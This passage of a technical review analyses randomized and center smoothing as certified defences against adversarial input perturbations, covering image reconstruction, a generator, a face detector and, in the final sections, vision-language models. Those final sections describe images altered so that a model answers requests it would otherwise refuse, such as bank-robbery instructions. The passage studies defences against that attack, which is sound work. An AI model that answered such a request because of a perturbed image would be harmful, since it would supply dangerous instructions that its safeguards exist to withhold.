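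Hsu and Sabato use the same rule but require each ball to contain a strict majority. They split a dataset into groups, compute an estimate from each, and return the estimate with the smallest such ball. Kumar and Goldstein cite neither paper. In the privacy setting, changing one record alters only a few of the results, whereas perturbing a smoothed model's input can change every output.

Hsu and Sabato's proof also shows that Smooth doesn't need its second batch. Suppose more than half of the outputs sampled at $x'$ lie within $\hat R$ of the clean center. These outputs are within $2\hat R$ of each other, so the output that Smooth selects has a median distance of at most $2\hat R$. The ball of radius $2\hat R$ around the selected output therefore contains at least half of the sample. The ball of radius $\hat R$ around the clean center contains more than half, so the two balls share a sampled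 output, and the selected output is at most $3\hat R$ from the clean center.

This argument requires only a majority in the first batch at $x'$. The true share in the ball is above $\tfrac12 + \Delta$, so by Hoeffding's inequality the chance of missing a majority is at most $e^{-2n\Delta^2}$. For $n = 10{,}000$ and $\Delta = 0.05$, this is $e^{-50}$, about $2 \times 10^{-22}$. One could drop the second batch and keep the same certificate, which would halve the computation in Smooth and mean it never abstains. Alternatively, a margin of $\Delta = 0.0163$ would be enough for a failure probability of 0.5%.

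### Certify

Certify starts from the center that Smooth returned for the clean input and looks for $\hat R$. By the Gaussian bound, a ball keeps more than $\tfrac12 + \Delta$ of the outputs after every permitted perturbation if it holds more than

$$p = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}\left(\tfrac12 + \Delta\right) + h\right)$$

of the clean outputs. Certify runs the base model on $m$ new noisy copies of the clean input and computes the distance from each output to the center. If it took the radius that covers exactly a share $p$ of these distances, the true share could be too small by bad luck. It therefore aims for a slightly larger share,

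$$q = p + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha_2)}{2m}} ,$$

where $\alpha_2$ is the accepted failure probability. $\hat R$ is the $q$-quantile of the distances, meaning the radius that covers a share $q$ of them, and Certify returns $3\hat R$. The added margin comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits the largest gap between a sampled distribution and the true one.

With $\Delta = 0.05$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.005$, the shares are as follows.

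| $h$ | Ideal threshold $\Phi(h)$ | $p$ | $q$ for $m = 1{,}000{,}000$ | $q$ for $m = 10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 87.0% | 87.1% | 88.6% |
| 1.5 | 93.3% | 94.8% | 95.0% | 96.4% |
| 2 | 97.7% | 98.3% | 98.5% | 99.95% |

At $h = 2$ with a million samples, about 15,000 distances lie above $\hat R$. With ten thousand samples, $\hat R$ is roughly the fifth-largest distance, so a few extreme outputs determine the certificate. Suppose a face detector finds no face on 0.1% of the noisy copies. Kumar and Goldstein count a missing box as zero overlap, which is a Jaccard distance of 1. About ten of the ten thousand distances then equal 1, so $\hat R$ is probably 1 and the certified bound is 3. With a million samples, the detector could miss the face on 1% of the copies without raising $\hat R$ to 1.

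If $q$ exceeds 1, no quantile exists and certification fails. This happens when $h$ is above about 2.82 with a million samples, or about 2.01 with ten thousand. Kumar and Goldstein certified face boxes at $h = 2$ with ten thousand samples, just below the limit.

Much of this difficulty comes from the choice of inequality. The margin in $q$ has the same width at every quantile, although shares near 100% vary much less from sample to sample than shares near 50%. At $h = 2$, the margin is about 13 times the standard deviation of the sampled share, although about 2.6 standard deviations would give 99.5% confidence. If a ball held exactly 98.3% of the outputs, an average of about 168 in ten thousand would fall outside it, with a standard deviation of 13. A direct binomial calculation would let $\hat R$ be roughly the 135th-largest distance instead of the fifth-largest, at the same stated confidence.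 It would also raise the limits on $h$ to about 4.3 for a million samples and 3.1 for ten thousand. It would need no further runs of the base model, and it would help most when a few noisy copies produce extreme outputs.

### The cost of one certificate

Smooth runs the base model $2n$ times and Certify runs it another $m$ times. With the default settings of $n = 10{,}000$ and $m = 1{,}000{,}000$, computing an output takes 20,000 runs, and certifying it brings the total to 1,020,000. Kumar and Goldstein report one to three minutes per certified input on a single graphics card, although they used far fewer samples for the face detector and the image generator.

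Computing the distances takes additional time. Certify computes only $m$ distances, all to the same center, and can discard each output after measuring it. Smooth compares every output in its first batch with every other, which makes about 50 million pairs for $n = 10{,}000$. It also has to store all the outputs until it finds the center. A colour image of 1024 by 1024 pixels takes about 12.6 megabytes at four bytes per value, so ten thousand of them need about 126 gigabytes.

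### Smooth-HD for large outputs

In their appendix, Kumar and Goldstein describe Smooth-HD, a version that needs less computation and memory because it considers only about 30 outputs as possible centers. It draws these candidates first and keeps them in memory. It then draws $n$ further outputs in batches, discarding each batch after measuring the distance from every candidate to every output in it. Finally, it picks the candidate with the smallest median distance to the $n$ outputs and checks it on a fresh sample, as Smooth does.

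With $n = 10{,}000$, this requires computing 300,000 distances instead of 50 million. With a batch size of 150, only 180 images are in memory at once, which take up about 2.3 gigabytes in the example above. The number of base-model runs hardly changes.

Thirty candidates are enough because the proof requires only one to land in the smallest ball that holds slightly more than half of the probability. A candidate in that ball is close enough to the other outputs there to give the same factor of two as before. Each candidate misses the ball with probability below one half, so all 30 miss it with probability below $2^{-30}$, or about one in a billion. Kumar and Goldstein leave this chance out of their stated failure probability.

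They state the guarantee for distances that obey only the relaxed triangle inequality, so the factor $\gamma$ enters twice. Two outputs in a ball of radius $\hat r$ can be $2\gamma\hat r$ apart, so the chosen ball can have that radius. Joining the clean and perturbed centers through a shared output multiplies the sum of the two radii by $\gamma$ again:

$$\epsilon_2 = \gamma\left(\hat R + 2\gamma \hat R\right) = \gamma(1+2\gamma)\hat R .$$

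For an ordinary distance, $\gamma = 1$ and the bound is again $3\hat R$. For squared distances and LPIPS, $\gamma = 2$ and the bound is $10\hat R$.

Taking square roots, as with Theorem 1, gives a slightly better bound for squared distances. It does not change which candidate has the smallest median, and the center moves by at most $3\sqrt{\hat R}$ in the square-rooted distance, or $9\hat R$ after squaring. The same applies to LPIPS if its weights are nonnegative. Kumar and Goldstein's certificates for generated images could therefore be 10% smaller with no extra computation.

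### What the 99% refers to

Kumar and Goldstein set both $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ to 0.005 and state that, with probability at least 0.99, the bound holds for all $x'$ within the input radius. Whether "for all" comes before or after the probability matters because Smooth draws new noise on every run, so the center at $x'$ is random and two runs on the same input can return different outputs.

Certify estimates $\hat R$ once, at the clean input. With probability at least 99.5%, $\hat R$ is large enough for the Gaussian bound to guarantee the required majority at every permitted $x'$ at once. The other 0.5% concerns the center at $x'$. Kumar and Goldstein's proof assumes that the ball around this center satisfies the conditions Smooth is designed to meet, but Smooth meets them with probability $1-\alpha_1$ in each run, not in all possible runs together.

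The proof therefore supports 99% for any single $x'$, even one the attacker chooses after seeing the clean output and the certificate, as long as Smooth draws its noise at $x'$ afterwards. The 99% does not extend to all $x'$ simultaneously. If the base model has even a small chance of returning a distant output, each run has some chance of drawing mostly distant outputs, and over an unlimited number of independent runs this will eventually happen.

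Relying on $\alpha_1$ alone gives poor protection even against finitely many attempts, because 200 attempts with a failure chance of up to 0.5% each could add up to 100%. The majority argument from Hsu and Sabato's proof largely removes this problem. Once $\hat R$ is correct, each attempt exceeds the bound with a probability of at most about $2 \times 10^{-22}$ at the default settings, so a billion attempts would succeed with a probability of at most about $2 \times 10^{-13}$. For Smooth-HD, the main risk is that none of the 30 candidates lands near the clean center, which at $\Delta = 0.05$ has a probability below $0.45^{30}$, or about $4 \times 10^{-11}$, per attempt.

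Using the same list of noise vectors for every input would make the smoothed model deterministic, but it would not justify the claim about all $x'$. An attacker who knew the list could search for an $x'$ at which those noise vectors lead to bad outputs, and Hoeffding's inequality does not apply when the input is chosen based on the noise. Fresh noise that the attacker cannot predict is safer.

The certificate also does not guarantee that Smooth will return an output at $x'$. If Smooth abstains there, there is no distance to bound. An attacker has little control over whether this happens, since abstention depends mainly on chance differences between two batches of samples from the same input. A system that must always answer can skip the second batch and rely on the majority argument instead.

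## Experiments on image reconstruction and super-resolution

Kumar and Goldstein (2021) ran the first experiments with center smoothing in *Center Smoothing for Certifiably Robust Vector-Valued Functions*. They certified models for two image tasks on MNIST (grey handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels). They chose small, simple networks that are easy to train because they cared more about showing that the method works in many settings than about image quality.

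### Where the attacker acts

One of the models is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the image from it. The list has 256 numbers, compared with 784 pixel values in an MNIST digit and 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 photograph. The attacker changes the image before it enters the network.

The other task, image reconstruction, imitates a scanner. A matrix of random Gaussian numbers turns the image into 256 measurements, and the model has to recover the image from them. It applies the matrix's pseudo-inverse, a standard linear operation, to get a rough image, then passes that through a similar autoencoder. Here the attacker changes the measurements, which correspond to a scanner's raw data.

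An input radius of 1.0 therefore limits the change to the picture itself in the autoencoder task, but the change to the measurements in the reconstruction task. How much the rough image can then change depends on the scale of the matrix, which Kumar and Goldstein describe only as Gaussian. If the matrix entries have variance 1, a change of size 1.0 in the measurements of an MNIST digit changes the rough image by at most about 0.08. If they have variance 1/256, another common choice, the limit is about 1.3.

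Kumar and Goldstein certified fifty random test images at input radii from 0.2 to 1.0, with $h$ set to 1.5 and 2. They plotted the median certified output radius and the median smoothing error, which is the distance between the outputs of the base model and the smoothed model on the same clean input. They trained each base model on inputs with the same level of noise that smoothing adds.

The experiments use a lot of noise. At an input radius of 1.0 and $h = 2$, the noise level is 0.5, or half the brightness range of a pixel. Over a whole MNIST digit, the noise typically has a Euclidean size of 14, while the attacker can change the image by at most 1.0.

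### A scale for total variation distance

The main experiments measure outputs by total variation distance. If $D = I_1 - I_2$ is the pixel-by-pixel difference between two images, the distance is

$$d(I_1, I_2) = \sum_{(i,j)} |D_i - D_j| ,$$

where the sum runs over pairs of neighbouring pixels in the same row or column. For colour images, one adds the sums for the three colour channels.

To give a scale for their plots, Kumar and Goldstein state the largest possible distance as 1458 for MNIST and 5766 for CIFAR-10. The correct values are twice as large, 2916 and 11,532. Their figures are the numbers of neighbouring pairs, $2 \times 27 \times 27$ and $6 \times 31 \times 31$, which would be the maxima if each pair contributed at most 1. But $D$ can be 1 at one pixel and $-1$ at the next, so a pair can contribute 2. Every pair does so when the two images are opposite checkerboards. The published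 figures are the largest possible distance between an image and a uniform grey one.

Neither set of maxima is a good standard for judging the certified radii, because real pictures are much closer together than opposite checkerboards. For example, a white vertical bar 20 pixels tall and 3 wide on a black background looks like the digit 1. Its distance from an empty image is the length of its outline, 46. A certified radius of 46 would therefore not rule out the digit disappearing completely, even though 46 is small next to 1458.

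Another baseline is a model that copies its input. An attacker with a budget of 1.0 can add a faint checkerboard that changes every MNIST pixel by 1/28, or about 9 of 255 brightness steps. This moves the copied image by a total variation distance of 104, or 208 for the equivalent attack on CIFAR-10. A certified radius below these values would prove that a smoothed autoencoder is more stable than the copying model at this input radius.

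### What the certificates showed

Kumar and Goldstein present the results as plots and describe only the trends in words. In all their experiments, the median certified radius and median smoothing error rose with the input radius, and the smoothing error stayed well below the certified radius. They conclude that the method gives meaningful certificates without much loss in the base model's performance.

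The smoothing error only weakly supports the second half of that conclusion, because it measures how closely the smoothed model matches the base model, not how closely either matches the true image. Kumar and Goldstein also trained a separate base model for each noise level, so the comparison is with a different network each time. A network that had learned to blur heavily could have a small smoothing error and still produce poor images.

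The distance between the smoothed reconstruction and the true image would be more useful. By the triangle inequality, adding it to the certified radius would bound the reconstruction's error under attack. For example, if the clean reconstruction is within 5 of the true image and a permitted attack can move it by at most 10, the attacked reconstruction stays within 15 of the true image.

The gap between the two plotted quantities also does not show how loose the certificates are. Measuring this would require attacking the smoothed model and comparing how far its output moved with the certified radius, but the experiments include no such attack. The medians also do not show how large the certificates were for the harder half of the test images.

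The certificates were smaller at $h = 2$ than at $h = 1.5$, even though the ball has to hold 98.5% of the sample at $h = 2$ and only 95.0% at $h = 1.5$. But for the same input radius, $h = 2$ uses 25% less noise. Kumar and Goldstein suggest that the lower noise makes the outputs less scattered, and in these experiments that effect outweighed the stricter requirement. It might not for a model that returns an extreme output on, say, 3% of the noisy copies.

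### Comparison with a bound for averages

Kumar and Goldstein repeated the experiments with Euclidean distance, for which they had a baseline. In 2019, Adva Wolf derived a limit on how far the output can move under mean smoothing, the alternative that returns the average of the noisy outputs. As Kumar and Goldstein restate it, the limit is

$$\left(\max \|f\|_2 + \min \|f\|_2\right) \operatorname{erf}\left(\frac{\epsilon_1}{2\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right).$$

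The last factor is the probability that a normally distributed variable falls within $h/2$ standard deviations of its mean, which is 68% at $h = 2$. The Euclidean norm of an image ranges from 0 for all black to a maximum for all white, which is $\sqrt{784} = 28$ for MNIST and $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55.4$ for CIFAR-10. The limits are therefore 19.04 for MNIST and 37.69 for CIFAR-10.

The certificates from center smoothing were below these values at every input radius, for both tasks and both datasets, but these values are a weak standard. No two MNIST images are more than 28 apart, so a bound of 19.04 rules out only the most distant third of the range. It allows a root-mean-square pixel change of about 0.68 of the full brightness range, or a peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 3 dB. Guaranteeing 30 dB, the level Choi and colleagues treat as visually identical, would require a certified radius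 below about 0.9 for MNIST and 1.8 for CIFAR-10.

The comparison is also between a local guarantee and a global one. Wolf's limit holds for every input and every network with outputs in the given range, so one can calculate it without running the network. Center smoothing uses about a million samples around one image, and its smaller certificates show the benefit of measuring how a particular network behaves near that image. A local bound for averages might also be smaller than the global one, so the results do not show that centers move less than averages.

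The choice of $h = 2$ also favours center smoothing. Wolf's limit depends on the input radius and the noise level only through $h$, and it shrinks as $h$ falls, to 10.7 for MNIST at $h = 1$. Reaching $h = 1$ at the same input radius requires twice the noise, which would probably make the averaged picture blurrier, but a full comparison would include $h = 1$.

The formula is wrong for some models whose outputs can be negative. Suppose the base model returns 1 for positive inputs, $-1$ for negative inputs and 0 at zero. Its largest output norm is 1 and its smallest is 0, but the average can move by twice the stated limit. The numbers for MNIST and CIFAR-10 are still correct, because two images with pixel values between 0 and 1 are never further apart than the norm of the all-white image.

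### Angular distance and training without noise

Kumar and Goldstein also certified angular distance with the same models and settings, and they report similar trends. Pixel values are never negative, so the angle between two images is at most 90 degrees and their angular distance is at most 0.5. The certificate is therefore uninformative for images once $\hat R$ reaches one sixth, rather than one third as for general vectors.

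To test how much the results depend on noisy training, Kumar and Goldstein also certified total variation distance for networks trained on clean data. They found that both the certified radius and the smoothing error got worse, but they still describe the certificates as non-trivial.

This result makes sense because a network trained to recover a clean picture from noisy data learns to map many noisy copies to nearly the same output, so a smaller ball contains the outputs. Training only on clean images doesn't encourage this. The size of the certificate therefore depends on how well the base model removes the smoothing noise.

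### Super-resolution

Kumar and Goldstein motivate center smoothing partly by citing attacks that distort the images upscaling networks produce, and they warn that the damage can carry over to later tasks that use those images. But they ran no experiment on super-resolution, and nobody appears to have published a center-smoothing certificate for an upscaling network since.

Computing time is one obstacle, because each certificate takes about a million runs of the network. Kumar and Goldstein's small networks finished these in at most three minutes, so they must have processed more than 5,000 inputs per second. An upscaling network that handles 20 images per second would need about 14 hours.

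The certified distances would also look larger simply because the outputs have more pixels. The simplest upscaling method turns each pixel into a 4 by 4 block of identical pixels. Each change is then repeated in 16 pixels, so a change of Euclidean size 1 in the small image becomes a change of size 4 in the large one. Total variation distance also grows about fourfold, because every edge between two pixels becomes four times as long. A certified radius of 4 for an input radius of 1 would therefore not be a concern, since even this method, which adds no detail, changes its output by that much.

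Under total variation distance, certified bounds tend to be larger for networks that invent fine detail. If two upscaled images differ in texture at the level of single pixels, every pair of neighbouring pixels can add to the distance. By Kumar and Goldstein's count, a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 5,766 such pairs, and one of 128 by 128 pixels has 96,774, about 17 times as many. Suppose the average contribution per pair is 0.02 and $\hat R$ equals the sum of the contributions. The certified radius is then about 350 for the small picture and 5,800 for the large one, although the average difference is the same. Dividing the distance by the number of pairs would make the two radii comparable.

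### Training with noise instead of smoothing

If a large part of the benefit comes from noisy training, one could train with noise and skip the smoothing. Researchers call this jittering. Krainovic, Soltanolkotabi and Heckel (2023), in *Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering*, studied how well it protects image reconstruction. They judge a model $f$ by its robust risk,

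$$R_\epsilon(f) = \mathbb E\left[\max_{\|e\|_2 \le \epsilon} \|f(y+e) - x\|_2^2\right],$$

where $x$ is the true image and $y$ is its noisy measurement. This is the average, over images, of the largest squared error an attacker can cause. Unlike a certified radius, it penalizes a model that is stable but inaccurate.

Krainovic and colleagues analyzed a simple case in which the true signals lie in a known flat subspace, the measurement adds random noise, and the model is linear. The most robust model projects the measurement onto the subspace and then multiplies the result by a factor $\alpha$ below 1. Stronger attackers require a smaller $\alpha$. They proved that training with the right amount of extra noise yields exactly the same model, so training doesn't require searching for attacks.

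Suppose the signal has an average energy (squared Euclidean size) of 1, the measurement noise inside the subspace has energy 0.16, and the attacker can make a change of size 0.5. The best factor is $\alpha = 0.86$ without an attacker and 0.68 with one. Jittering with noise of energy 0.31 inside the subspace gives the factor 0.68. For every input, the resulting model's output moves by at most 0.68 times the size of the perturbation, but the average squared error on clean measurements rises from 0.138 to 0.176.

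Center smoothing needs far more noise than jittering. If the subspace has 100 dimensions, the jittering noise has a standard deviation of about 0.055 per coordinate. Center smoothing at $h = 2$ would need 0.25 to cover the same attack, and that noise would have about six times the energy of the signal. It needs this much because its guarantee holds without any assumptions about the base model.

For neural networks, the evidence for jittering comes from experiments. Krainovic and colleagues trained U-nets, a common type of image network, some with jittering and others with adversarial training, which repeatedly searches for damaging perturbations and trains on them. Jittering was as effective as adversarial training at removing noise from images. It also improved robustness in deblurring and in recovering images from few measurements, but could be less effective than adversarial training on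 these two tasks. Other researchers have reported mixed results, including a deblurring network that remained sensitive to attacks after training with noise.

Krainovic and colleagues explain that randomized smoothing builds a new model around the original network, whereas jittering only changes how the original network is trained. A jittered network needs one run per image instead of thousands. But their theorem does not apply to nonlinear networks, and for these networks jittering gives no bound on how far the output can move. Kumar and Goldstein combined the two techniques, and their test with clean training data suggests that the techniques complement each other.

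### Limiting amplification inside the network

A different approach is to limit how strongly the network can amplify changes in its input. A function is $L$-Lipschitz if its output never moves by more than $L$ times the change in its input. *Lipschitz-Controlled Flow Matching for Robust Image Restoration* (Hotegni, Sonntag and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to restoring degraded photographs of faces.

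Their models use flow matching, in which a network repeatedly tells an image in which direction to change. In one version, the process starts from the degraded photograph plus some noise and moves gradually towards a sharp face. If the network's direction is $\rho$-Lipschitz in the current image, the gap between two runs can grow at a rate of at most $\rho$ times its current size. Over the whole process, a change of size $\|\delta\|$ in the photograph can therefore grow to at most

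$$e^{\rho}\|\delta\| .$$

The bound allows amplification by a factor of 2.7 at $\rho = 1$ and 20 at $\rho = 3$. It is exact for a flow that pushes images apart as fast as possible, but a flow with the same $\rho$ can also pull them together.

In the other version, the process starts from pure noise, and the network receives the degraded photograph at every step. If the network's direction is also $\rho_c$-Lipschitz in the photograph, the bound becomes $\frac{\rho_c}{\rho}(e^\rho - 1)\|\delta\|$. A small difference can still grow during the remaining steps, so making the network less sensitive to the photograph is not enough. Both bounds assume that the two runs use the same random noise.

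Hotegni and colleagues' method, LipsFlower, restricts parts of the network that tend to amplify changes. During training, it also searches for perturbations that change the network's direction too much and penalizes them. The researchers tested it on 3,000 photographs of 512 by 512 pixels, using an attack that uses only the model's outputs. The gain in the table is the size of the output change divided by the size of the input change.

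| Starting point | Method | Mean gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded photograph | Standard flow matching | 0.52 | 1.74 |
| Degraded photograph | LipsFlower | 0.47 | 1.16 |
| Pure noise | Standard flow matching | 0.23 | 0.95 |
| Pure noise | LipsFlower | 0.26 | 0.56 |

LipsFlower reduced the largest gain in both versions, but it slightly raised the mean gain in the version that starts from noise. Image quality fell by 0.31 dB when the process started from the photograph and by 2.32 dB when it started from noise. Some older face-restoration methods were much more fragile. ELIR, for example, amplified perturbations by a factor of 12.8 on average.

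These gains are not certified bounds. Hotegni and colleagues state that LipsFlower gives no global Lipschitz guarantee, so the bounds above apply only if the trained network satisfies their assumptions. The attack was also fairly weak, since it had 20 steps of two queries each to search for a bad direction among 786,432 pixel values. A stronger attack might find larger gains.

Center smoothing could offer a proof here, but hardly for perturbations this large. The attack could change each pixel value by 0.01 on average (as a root mean square), or 8.9 in Euclidean size over the whole photograph. Certifying against that at $h = 2$ requires a noise level of 4.4, more than four times the full brightness range of a pixel. Only the coarse structure of a face would survive that much noise, and the network would have to fill in the rest.

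## Experiments on generated images and face boxes

The reconstruction networks had been trained on noisy inputs, which prepared them for the noise that smoothing adds. Kumar and Goldstein also certified two pre-trained models, an image generator and a face detector, without adapting them to noise. The detector's certificates are the easiest in the paper to interpret, and the generator's are among the hardest.

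### An image generator

BigGAN is a generative adversarial network, an image generator trained against a second network that learns to distinguish its pictures from real ones. Kumar and Goldstein used a version trained on ImageNet that turns 128 latent numbers into a colour picture of 128 by 128 pixels. The attacker may change the latent vector by up to a fixed Euclidean distance, which ranges from 0.01 to 0.05 across the tests. Kumar and Goldstein measured the distance between pictures with LPIPS and certified fifty random latent vectors with Smooth-HD, at $h = 1$ and $h = 1.5$.

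These input radii are very small. Generators of this kind usually draw each latent number from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, so two random latent vectors are about 16 apart. An input radius of 0.05 is about 1/320 of that distance.

The certified output radius rose faster with the input radius than in the paper's other experiments, while the smoothing error stayed low. The smoothed model's pictures looked much like BigGAN's own. Kumar and Goldstein attribute the faster rise to the factor of 10 for LPIPS. That explains at most part of it, because LPIPS also squares the differences between features. If the features change in proportion to the noise, doubling the input radius at a fixed $h$ makes the certified output radius four times as large. Comparing slopes across experiments is also risky because each distance has its own units.

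The low smoothing error is weaker evidence than it looks. The noise is added symmetrically around the clean latent vector, so BigGAN's picture for that vector will usually be closer to the center than most of the noisy pictures. A ball of radius $\hat R$ around the center contains roughly nine tenths of the noisy pictures or more, and the certified radius is ten times $\hat R$. Almost any generator should therefore have a smoothing error below a tenth of the certified radius.

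Kumar and Goldstein explain the small input radii by the low dimension of the latent space, which has 128 numbers, while an image has hundreds or thousands of pixel values. The Gaussian bound does not depend on the number of dimensions, so the difference must come from how the model responds to noise. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph carry similar information, so a network can average out noise. Averaging a 4 by 4 block, for example, cuts the noise to a quarter. Latent numbers don't have this redundancy. A noisy latent vector is another latent vector, and a good generator makes a different picture from it. Training on noisy inputs helped the reconstruction networks, but it would probably make a generator's pictures less varied.

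One setting in this experiment cannot be right. The preprint gives the margin $\Delta$ as 0.8, and so does the conference version by Kumar and Goldstein, although both limit $\Delta$ to values between 0 and 1/2. A ball would then have to hold more than 130% of the outputs. This is probably a misprint for 0.08, and the other settings fit that value:

- With batches of 2,000, the usual $\Delta = 0.05$ would make the procedure abstain in roughly a quarter of all runs because of sampling error. At 0.08 this falls to about 0.5%, which is also the rate for the face detector with its batches of 5,000 and $\Delta = 0.05$.
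- With $\Delta = 0.08$ and $m = 10{,}000$, certification fails at $h = 2$ because $q$ exceeds 1. BigGAN is the one main experiment in which Kumar and Goldstein did not use $h = 2$.

If $\Delta$ was 0.08, $\hat R$ had to cover 90.2% of the sampled distances at $h = 1$ and 97.2% at $h = 1.5$.

Each certificate took about three minutes on one graphics card. In that time BigGAN generated about 14,000 pictures: 30 candidate centers, two batches of $n = 2000$, and $m = 10{,}000$ more for the certificate. At the same speed, the default settings with a million samples would take more than three and a half hours. Diffusion models would need more computation per picture because they build each one from random noise by running a network many times. Their starting noise could serve as the latent vector, but at 50 network runs per picture, 14,000 pictures would require 700,000 runs.

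### Face boxes

In the second experiment, Kumar and Goldstein smoothed the face detector MTCNN on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They measured the Jaccard distance between boxes, with $n = 5000$ and $m = 10{,}000$. They varied the input radius from 0.1 to 0.5 and tested $h = 1$ and $h = 2$.

At $h = 2$, the certified distance stayed below 0.2 at every input radius, so the box for a perturbed photograph must overlap the box for the clean one by at least 80%. For a box 100 pixels wide, the bound allows a sideways shift of up to 11 pixels. The bound also rules out an attack that makes the smoothed detector miss the face, because a missing box counts as a distance of 1.

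Kumar and Goldstein plot medians over fifty photographs, so the 80% figure applies to at least half of them at each input radius. When they write that "even the worst bounding box" overlaps this much, they mean the box under the worst perturbation of a photograph, not the box for the worst photograph.

A certified distance below 0.2 means that $\hat R$ was below 0.067. At these settings, $\hat R$ is roughly the fifth-largest sampled distance. So for a typical photograph, at most about five noisy copies in 10,000 produced a box that overlapped the center by less than 93%, including any on which MTCNN found no face. That is impressive for a detector that wasn't trained on noisy images. At an input radius of 0.5, the noise level was 0.25, a quarter of the brightness range if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

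The attacker is still limited to small changes. The largest input radius in the experiment is 0.5. Spread evenly over one of CelebA's cropped photographs, which measure 178 by 218 pixels, a change of that size moves each colour value by about 0.4 of a brightness step. Even a faint sticker exceeds the limit, because a change of a fifth of the brightness range over a patch of 10 by 10 pixels has a Euclidean size of 3.5, seven times the largest radius.

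The detector did better than the generator partly because its factor was 3 instead of 10, but the task probably matters more. Noise in a photograph does not move the face, so a good detector should return nearly the same box for every noisy copy. CelebA makes this easier, since most of its photographs show one large face. A generator has no correct output that stays fixed while its input varies. The Jaccard distance is also easier to interpret, because an overlap of 80% means the same for every photograph and every detector.

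Median smoothing, a simpler method that Kumar and Goldstein cite but do not test here, might have given even smaller certificates. It treats a model's output as a number and returns the median over the noisy copies. It could be applied to a face box one edge at a time, since each edge is a single number. By the Gaussian bound, a perturbation at $h = 2$ can move the median no further than the 2.3rd or 97.7th percentile of the clean outputs, with no extra factor of 2 or 3.

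Suppose the center box is 100 pixels square with every edge at its median position, and no noisy box has an edge more than one pixel away. Median smoothing then guarantees an overlap of at least 96%. For center smoothing, $\hat R$ could be as large as 0.04, which gives a certified distance of 0.12 and guarantees an overlap of only 88%. Medians are at a disadvantage when there are two faces, because the median box can combine edges from different boxes.

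### Certifying a category instead of a distance

A vision-language model takes an image and a text prompt and returns text. An attacker can alter the image so that the model answers a prompt it would otherwise refuse, such as a request for instructions for robbing a bank. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) turns the problem back into classification instead of certifying a distance between the responses to the original and altered images.

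They add a second model, called the oracle, that assigns each response to a category. They describe three versions:

- For content moderation, the oracle labels each response harmful or harmless.
- For robots, the categories are the available commands, such as "gripper-open" or "base-forward", and the oracle only corrects typing errors.
- For general answers, the oracle compares each new response with the earlier ones. If it finds one with the same meaning, that answer gets another vote. Otherwise the new response starts a group of its own.

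The smoothed model adds Gaussian noise to the image, leaves the prompt unchanged and takes a majority vote over the categories. Cohen and colleagues' certificate for classifiers then applies directly.

As with labels, center smoothing would give the same kind of guarantee for a distance that is 0 within a category and 1 between categories. The category approach does not limit changes within a category. If the categories are harmful and harmless, perturbing the image could turn a correct description into a false one without affecting the certificate. Seferis and colleagues point out that in the moderation version, the smoothed model returns only the label, not a response.

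Another problem with grouping answers by meaning is that the oracle might judge answer A equivalent to B and B equivalent to C, but A different from C. This breaks the triangle inequality, since A and C are at distance 1 even though both are at distance 0 from B. The groups then depend on the order in which the answers arrive, but the certificate requires fixed categories. Seferis and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a finite set of answer types.

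### When the oracle makes mistakes

Seferis and colleagues also correct for an oracle that mislabels responses. Let $p$ be the true share of harmless responses, $q$ the share the oracle labels harmless, and $e$ its error rate. Then

$$q = p(1-e) + (1-p)e, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{q-e}{1-2e} .$$

If the oracle labels 90% of the responses harmless and is wrong 5% of the time, the true share is 94.4%. At a noise level of 0.5, correcting for the oracle's errors raises the certified radius from 0.64 to 0.80, if we ignore sampling error.

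The correction requires the exact error rate. If 5% is only an upper limit and the oracle makes no mistakes, the true share is 90% and a radius of 0.80 is too large. Seferis and colleagues prove that the uncorrected share is safe to use as long as the error rate is below one half.

Both results assume that the oracle errs equally often in each direction. Suppose 60% of the responses are harmful, and the oracle labels 30% of those as harmless but makes no other mistakes. It then labels 58% of all responses harmless, so with enough samples the procedure certifies "harmless" for a model whose responses are mostly harmful. The certificate still holds for the oracle's labels, most of which will remain "harmless" within the certified radius.

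### Fewer samples, smaller radii

Smoothing usually takes about 100,000 samples per input, according to *Scaling Randomized Smoothing to state-of-the-art Vision-Language Models* (Seferis et al.), and a large vision-language model is far too slow for that. The paper reports that two to three orders of magnitude fewer samples are enough "with minimal loss".

They derive an approximate formula for the average certified radius with $n$ samples, as a share of the radius with unlimited samples:

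$$1 - 1.64\,\frac{z_\alpha}{\sqrt n} .$$

Here $z_\alpha$ depends on the accepted failure probability and is about 3.29 for the 0.1% they use. The formula assumes that for most inputs at least 70% of the noisy copies get the same label. It gives 98% of the full radius for 100,000 samples, 83% for 1,000 and 46% for 100.

Seferis and colleagues tested this on the open model LLaVA 1.6, with the language model Gemma 2 as the oracle and a noise level of 0.5. They used harmful prompts from an earlier study of image attacks. With 100 samples, the average certified radius was about 60% of the radius with 1,000 samples and about half the radius with 10,000. The share of prompts they could certify at a given radius was around 10% lower than with 1,000 samples and 15% lower than with 10,000. One of the prompts they show could not be certified at any sample size, because the model's responses to the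 noisy images were mostly harmful.

The radius shrinks because a small sample cannot establish that a probability is close to 1. If all 100 responses are harmless, one can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that the true share of harmless responses is above 93.3%, which limits the radius to 0.75. With 10,000 out of 10,000, the limit is 1.60.

Certification is much faster with fewer samples. On four A100 graphics cards, certifying with up to about 50 samples took 1.6 seconds, about as long as a single response, because the cards can process the noisy images in parallel. With 100 samples it took 2.8 seconds, and with 1,000 about 38 seconds. Seferis and colleagues note that this speed advantage may disappear in a commercial service, which already fills its cards with requests from many users. Their certificates don't cover an attacker who rewrites the prompt, because text has no direct counterpart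 to the Gaussian noise added to images.

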